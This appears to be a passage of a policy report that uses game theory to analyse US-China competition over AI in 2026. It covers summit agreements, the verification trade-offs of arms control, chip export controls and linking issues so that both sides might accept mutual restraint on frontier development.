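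A government's statement or act reveals more about its payoffs when a government with different payoffs would be less likely to imitate it. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have stag-hunt or prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. If 90 per cent of stag-hunt governments and 80 per cent of prisoner's-dilemma governments would call for human control of AI, such a call should raise the observer's estimate of the chance of stag-hunt payoffs from 50 to only 53 per cent. Opening data centres to foreign inspectors would be more revealing. If 60 per cent of stag-hunt governments but only 10 per cent of the others would do that, it should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent.

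### What American officials say

American officials talk mostly about losing to China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues also quote its promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and its stated aim of "global AI dominance".

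Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to naming a worst outcome. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, these remarks mean the US government fears China's dominance above all. Even with that fear, it might not race if China held back, because its decision also depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is.

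President Trump has spoken about both winning at AI and its danger. He has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." The post, quoted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), ended by naming the Department of Justice as America's guardrail.

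These remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma, but they fit deadlock at least as well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a president would wish both countries could slow down, but Trump wrote as if neither wanted to. If he thinks the risk of catastrophe is small and faster development makes everyone richer, he may prefer both countries racing to both slowing down, and then better inspections would not change his mind.

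The game could also be chicken, since a government playing chicken would hide any fear of losing control. Trump's remarks fit a stag hunt less well. A president with stag hunt payoffs would gain by saying that the United States would slow down if China did, and Trump made no such offer.

American policy has been less single-minded than this language suggests. Rendall and colleagues find in it neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they take the repeated loosening of chip export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently tried to race. The administration tightened those controls again in November. A government that believed nothing else mattered would probably not have let its rival buy better chips, so either officials exaggerate the fear or other interests sometimes outweigh it.

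### Whether China is racing at all

Chinese leaders speak more about control. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". In July, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it.

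Both are easy ways to look responsible, and Roytburg notes that Xi's phrase closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. The new organisation also serves Chinese interests unrelated to losing control. Pakistan, one of its founding members, warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A government that takes this view could believe the danger is real and still see an American proposal for restraint as an attempt to stay ahead.

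Some scholars doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to it. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, and others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and gain from policies that favour them. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to earlier groups that exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

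A secret state programme to build superintelligence would look the same from outside as no programme at all. Investment does not prove that a state is pursuing superintelligence either. Alibaba's $53 billion plan for superintelligence is a company's commitment, not a state's, and a government might encourage such spending for economic growth.

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, China's leaders may not be afraid of losing control. They might hold back for at least three other reasons, and each would lead them to respond differently to events.

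| Why China might not be racing | What could start it racing |
|---|---|
| It fears losing control | A belief that the danger has fallen, or that America is about to win |
| It lacks the chips | Getting more chips |
| It expects to copy what America builds | Losing access to American models and research |
| It does not take superintelligence seriously | Evidence that superintelligence is near |

Only the first reason would give Beijing a lasting interest in mutual restraint. A government acting for any of the other reasons might sign an agreement that required it to give up nothing now, then break it once its circumstances changed.

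The American belief in a race with China could also cause one. Rendall and colleagues warn that if this belief takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, even if its leaders would have preferred mutual restraint.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He left chip controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

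By the end of Xi's state visit, both governments had put an agreement in writing. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. It also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the US president's preferred term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the same dialogue and channel and announces a further exchange in November, but it uses the term AI throughout. It also says the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

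Neither text limits how fast either country develops AI. The texts also leave unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel and what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

An incident channel is useful in all four games, because even two governments determined to race would rather not start a war over a misunderstanding. Agreeing to one is therefore little evidence of stag-hunt payoffs. Using it could be stronger evidence, because a government that reported one of its own models escaping control would admit a weakness and perhaps reveal a capability. An early and honest report would put more at risk than anything either leader has said. It might also backfire if the other side concluded that its own developers were safer and ought to win the race.

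On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The exchange would give each government some idea of how carefully the other works, which could make either less likely to rush because it wrongly thinks its rival is reckless. But it would not show whether either was willing to slow down. According to the article, Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

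Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump gave no details, and China's account repeated that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). By 28 November neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

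The military understanding limits how the two countries use AI, but not how quickly they build it. A state can keep a human in charge of every missile while its companies race to build a system that nobody can control. Bessent drew the same distinction, saying that human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two countries could therefore keep to the understanding and still face a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of development.

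Still, in about two months the president went from wanting to change nothing to accepting some minimum guardrails. This is hard to reconcile with deadlock on every AI question, though he may still prefer racing to slowing down. The two leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What people do in exercises

In RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise, which Predd and colleagues ran six times, participants advised an American president. They first received intelligence that China's ruling party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed it had already reached AGI and asked for government support. A facilitator playing the national security adviser led the discussion, and the group recommended a course of action.

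Participants' fears shaped their advice much as the model predicts. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants' views of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they considered steps that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

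The same uncertainties troubled both camps, who were being asked to act before they knew what this report calls the racing gain. Participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company had built AGI. They argued over exactly how the United States would suffer if China reached AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the lead would last. Many advocated more investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data.

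The exercise can't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, because its scenario has China racing from the first turn, and racing is the better reply to a racing rival in both games. In a more revealing version, the organisers would tell half the groups that inspectors had confirmed that China had stopped. If those groups still recommended a crash programme, they would be treating the game as a prisoner's dilemma or chicken.

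*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* over four years. In this broader game, players explore how AI might develop over many years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, but these repeatedly came under strain. This suggests that people can see the value of mutual restraint and still struggle to maintain it. However, the evidence is facilitators' observations rather than a controlled comparison, and the designers' assumptions about AI shape what players can do.

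Role-play is better at showing how people reason than at predicting what governments will do. Players don't lose an election or a war if they choose badly, and an American playing a Chinese leader can only act on American ideas about China. *Two Moonshots* avoids the second problem by asking only for American advice, but it therefore offers no evidence of how Beijing would respond.

### Whether fear of losing control is growing

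Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising and that this makes a mutual pause more plausible. They treat public opinion, expert warnings and government action as evidence of one trend, but the three have not changed in the same way.

The claim is strongest for the American public. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026). The questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than 30 points. The polls that Roussel and colleagues cite are also of Americans, so they don't measure how people in China feel.

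Experts have warned about the dangers of AI for years. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause, and hundreds of researchers and executives later compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI took these warnings to the UN Security Council, saying that AI had become a threat to global security and asking governments for shared rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways to verify them. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, expressed a fear of dominance instead, telling the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI.

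Government policy supports the claim least. Roussel and colleagues conclude that fear of losing control has become "a concrete driver of state policy", citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and according to Rendall and colleagues, cuts to the federal workforce early that year targeted most of the government's AI staff, including people working on safety. The 2026 dialogue is a partial recovery, but according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it includes no commitment to slow development.

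Public concern affects the game only if leaders share it or expect ignoring it to hurt them politically. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a governing party is also playing a domestic game, in which the next election may matter more than the country's long-term interest. Voters who fear AI could turn against an American president for racing, but they might also turn against one who let China win. Chinese leaders face no national elections, so an agreement that depended on public pressure would bind Washington more than Beijing.

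The fear of dominance may be rising too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the loser gets nothing, two equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause once each thinks a catastrophe would be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If leaders came to think that being dominated would be as bad as winning would be good, that threshold would rise to about 4.2. They could therefore come to see losing control as more than twice as bad as before, and the two countries could still be further from a stable pause.

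## Separating military and economic competition from shared frontier risk

A government that fears both its rival's dominance and a loss of control doesn't have to treat all AI alike. The United States and China could compete to sell AI, run factories with it and put it into weapons, while both held back from training the systems most likely to escape control. This would work only if a state could do well at using AI without building those systems.

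### Two games or one

Suppose developing frontier AI (the most capable systems) is a stag hunt, while using AI in the economy and the armed forces is a prisoner's dilemma. The last row of the table adds the two games' payoffs for states that must race in both or in neither.

| Choice | R | T | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier development | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| Applications | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
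| Both as a single choice | 9 | 11 | 1 | 4 | Prisoner's dilemma |

States that can make separate choices about the frontier and applications can hold back on the first and compete over the second, which gives each of them 6 + 1, or 7. Neither gains by changing course alone, because racing at the frontier would give it 5 + 1, or 6, and holding back on applications would give it 6 + 0, also 6. Racing on both is also an equilibrium, so the states still need to trust each other to hold back at the frontier.

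If each state must make a single choice covering both frontier AI and its applications, racing earns it 11 instead of 9 when its rival holds back, and 4 instead of 1 when its rival races. Both therefore race and get 4 each, although frontier AI is no more dangerous than before. At the frontier, the gain from racing (g) is 2 and the risk from the first racer (c) is 3. Applications add 3 to g and nothing to c, so the combined gain of 5 exceeds the risk of 3. Fear of a rival's dominance over the uses of AI now outweighs a fear of losing control that was strong enough to sustain restraint at the frontier.

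Partial fusion does less harm than full fusion. If a third or more of the applications payoffs depend on the frontier choice, mutual restraint at the frontier is no longer better than cheating. Below a third, restraint is still better, but it requires more trust. With a fifth of the payoffs tied to the frontier, the required confidence rises from 67 to 85 per cent.

### What ties applications to the frontier

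A better model can improve almost everything people build with it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI to electricity, which transformed both civilian life and warfare. A state that stops developing frontier models may therefore fall behind both industrially and militarily.

Frontier development and applications also draw on the same chips, staff and companies. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An agreement that shut the cluster down would stop all of them.

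Having the best model may be only a small advantage. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, expect victory to depend on who uses AI most effectively, since being first may matter less as frontier models become more accessible. They divide US-China competition into five races. The last column of the table describes how a pause in frontier development could affect each one.

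| Race | What the countries compete over | Effect of a frontier pause |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Reaching AGI | Stops or slows it |
| National security | Putting AI into military and intelligence work | Existing models could still spread |
| Economy | Putting AI into factories, logistics and health care | Existing models could still spread |
| Technology stack | Whose chips, data centres and standards other countries use | Continues |
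| Race to the bottom | Speed at the expense of safety | Removes much of the pressure |

The economic race is probably the easiest to separate from shared frontier risk. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and some of its factories run around the clock without workers. China can gain from this automation even if its best language model is months behind. Military adoption is harder to treat as ordinary competition because it carries a shared risk of accidental escalation.

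Kahl and Mitre distinguish a race to innovate, which they want the United States to win, from a race to the bottom, which they want both countries to avoid. They attribute the shared dangers to the race to the bottom, but the race to innovate creates much of the pressure to cut corners. They would give American laboratories more computing power and energy, while sharing information with China on incidents and safety practices. Like the 2026 dialogue between the two governments, this cooperation could make each country's project safer without slowing either, but reaching the frontier would still bring military and economic advantages.

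### Telling military from civilian AI

For any technology that states might want to control, Vaynman and Volpe ask whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the armed forces and the economy depend on it.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to arms control | Warships: states can monitor them without close inspection |
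| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: states have accepted close inspection | Cyber weapons and AI: the "dead zone" |

Inspectors have to look more closely when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and a close look reveals more about a state's other activities when the technology is used throughout the military and the economy. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking an AI model may need to see algorithms and training data that also support weapons and valuable products. In the dead zone, where both conditions hold, a state can't prove that it is complying without giving away secrets.

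Political choices can help outsiders distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them, while space rockets still stood above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, though arms control was not the reason for the change.

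Vaynman and Volpe hope that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could do something similar on purpose. Its members would put verifiable watermarks in military AI, run it on separate hardware, and make its decisions auditable. They would sell advanced military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. Companies might join to avoid losing customers. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if the Chemical Weapons Convention excluded it from regulated markets.

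A watermark can identify only the military systems that carry it. Members would need audits to find the others, and those audits could expose the secrets that made ordinary arms control unworkable. The cartel's separation of military and civilian systems also wouldn't address a government's fear of losing control, because a civilian company could train an uncontrollable system. Clearer labels might calm the competition over weapons without changing the frontier race.

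Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposed cartel depends on the first state to develop AGI not gaining a massive advantage that it could use to eliminate its adversaries. The cartel is therefore most likely to work when states have the least reason to fear a rival's dominance.

### What inspectors learn

In 2016 the world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states don't save more of this money by agreeing to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because states can let inspectors in. With enough monitoring, each side would detect the other's cheating immediately and respond, so neither would have to trust the other.

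Their explanation is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their own government fight the state they are inspecting. An agreement fails if no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose a secret attempt to build a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of success, and success would leave the cheat 5 units better off than being punished. Making the attempt lowers the cheat's payoff by 0.1, so the average gain from cheating is 0.4. The cheat loses the benefits of the agreement if the weapon works, because everyone then knows about it, or if the other side detects a failed attempt.

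| Monitoring | Chance that a cheat loses the benefits | Benefits needed to deter cheating | Benefits available | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies detect 20% of failed attempts | 28% | 1.43 | 1 | No |
| Inspectors detect 80% and learn nothing else | 82% | 0.49 | 1 | Yes |
| Inspectors detect 80% and learn secrets worth 0.6 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.4 | No |

In the last row, the inspecting state could break the agreement and use the secrets. The agreement has to give that state at least 0.6 to prevent this, which leaves too little to reward the other state for complying.

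Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no banned weapons to hide but still obstructed inspections, because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed militarily weaker, while Britain feared that inspections would reveal its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

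Daley applies the trade-off to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. Inspectors checking chips and network traffic might also learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, or which data centres did national security work. AI could reveal more by finding patterns in records that looked harmless when inspectors collected them, so better monitoring technology could make a government less willing to accept monitoring.

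To limit leaks, Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state has complied and let that state check the data they collect. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile government.

States can also leave out of a treaty whatever they can't agree to inspect. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required those inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover the largest training runs and exclude most military and commercial uses.

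### Whether a superintelligence project stands out

Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. But they think a superintelligence project would be fairly easy to distinguish from most civilian work, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. No economy would depend on a system that didn't yet exist. States could reveal less to inspectors by keeping the project's training clusters away from the computers that run military AI.

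This is plausible if superintelligence comes from a dedicated government project. If it comes from the next upgrade of a commercial model, the dangerous training run may look like any other. Companies and customers would also be counting on the upgrade before it existed, so the project would be part of the economy from the start.

Katzke and Futerman concede that better algorithms or distributed training would make control harder. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms cut that number by two thirds each year. After three years it would need about 3,700. If the developer could spread the run over 20 data centres, each would need only about 185 chips, and inspectors looking for one giant site would find nothing.

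Daley distinguishes two problems. Distributed training requires inspectors to recognise that work in many places is part of a single run. Better algorithms can let a state obey a limit on computing and still build the system the limit was meant to prevent. A model may also gain abilities by using more computing each time it answers, without a new training run.

The two governments could respond by lowering the limit, but a lower limit would cover more ordinary commercial work. Frontier AI would then move towards the dead zone even if it had started outside it. An agreement that relied on the size of training runs would therefore be easiest to verify in its first years, and the governments would have to find other signs of danger before those runs became small.

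### Two export controls

In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop Chinese companies from getting around American chip controls by renting the chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says the aim is to protect sensitive technology while promoting the legitimate commercial use of American products abroad. Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China.

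The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 Nvidia H200 chips, based on their published specifications, and far fewer than a frontier training run uses. The rule therefore covers much commercial computing as well as frontier development, treating the two games in the example as one. Morrison Foerster places it in a longer American effort to limit the computing available to Chinese companies for both military and civilian AI.

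The rule may have a large effect at the frontier. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). But the rule isn't mutual restraint, because it doesn't limit what American companies build. It could make the American lead large enough that the United States thinks it can pause without losing it, or it could convince Beijing that the United States wants dominance and won't pause.

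The rule adds together the computing power of data centres linked to work as a single system. This could be useful in a frontier agreement, because inspectors would need to do similar accounting to catch a distributed training run.

American policy is also inconsistent because the five races reward different things. A country can win the contest over technology stacks by selling its chips widely, but it may protect a lead in innovation by withholding them. In 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, justified selling advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by citing the need to win the AI race, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. The November rule tightened control over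 chips but formally abolished an unenforced control on model weights, which bear more directly on frontier risk.

China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). They would restrict deploying listed models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

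These controls mainly affect the competition over who uses whose technology, and they may keep some Chinese methods from rivals. They don't limit what Chinese companies develop at home. China's commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, which is a shared risk. But the draft exempts technology already made public in open-source releases or papers, so someone who wants to misuse a published model can still download it.

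### When linking issues helps

Separation is enough only if frontier development is already a stag hunt. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, the states will race at the frontier even if they can treat everything else separately. They may then do better by adding an issue on which they benefit from cooperating.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 6 to each state and racing alone is worth 7. Suppose the two states also give each other access to their markets, worth 1.5 to each, but only while both show restraint at the frontier. Mutual restraint is then worth 7.5, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which restraint is a state's better choice if it is more than 80 per cent confident that the other will also show restraint. Daley lists loss of market access as a possible penalty for breaking an AI agreement. Like other penalties, it would have to take effect well before AGI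 arrived.

Linkage can also help when states value concessions differently. Suppose accepting inspectors would lower China's payoff by 1 and raise the United States' payoff by 3, while opening the American market to China would lower the United States' payoff by 1 and raise China's by 3. Neither would make its concession for nothing, but each gains 2 if they exchange them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state similarly gives up arming in return for better terms in its dispute with another. Chips would be a risky reward for Chinese restraint at the frontier because they would also help China cheat. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, makes the broader point that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. Market access or help with medical AI would be a safer reward. Access to American models over the internet would be easier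 to withdraw than chips, although Chinese companies could use it for distillation.

Linking issues also makes an agreement vulnerable to unrelated disputes. If there is a one in three chance that a trade dispute will end market access anyway, that access is worth only 1 on average, and mutual restraint is no longer better than racing alone. Bessent avoided this risk by leaving chip controls out of his proposal for AI incident alerts. That made sense because both countries have reason to want an alert system on its own. A limit on frontier development would require much more of them, and a government that still sees the frontier as a prisoner's dilemma will want something in return.
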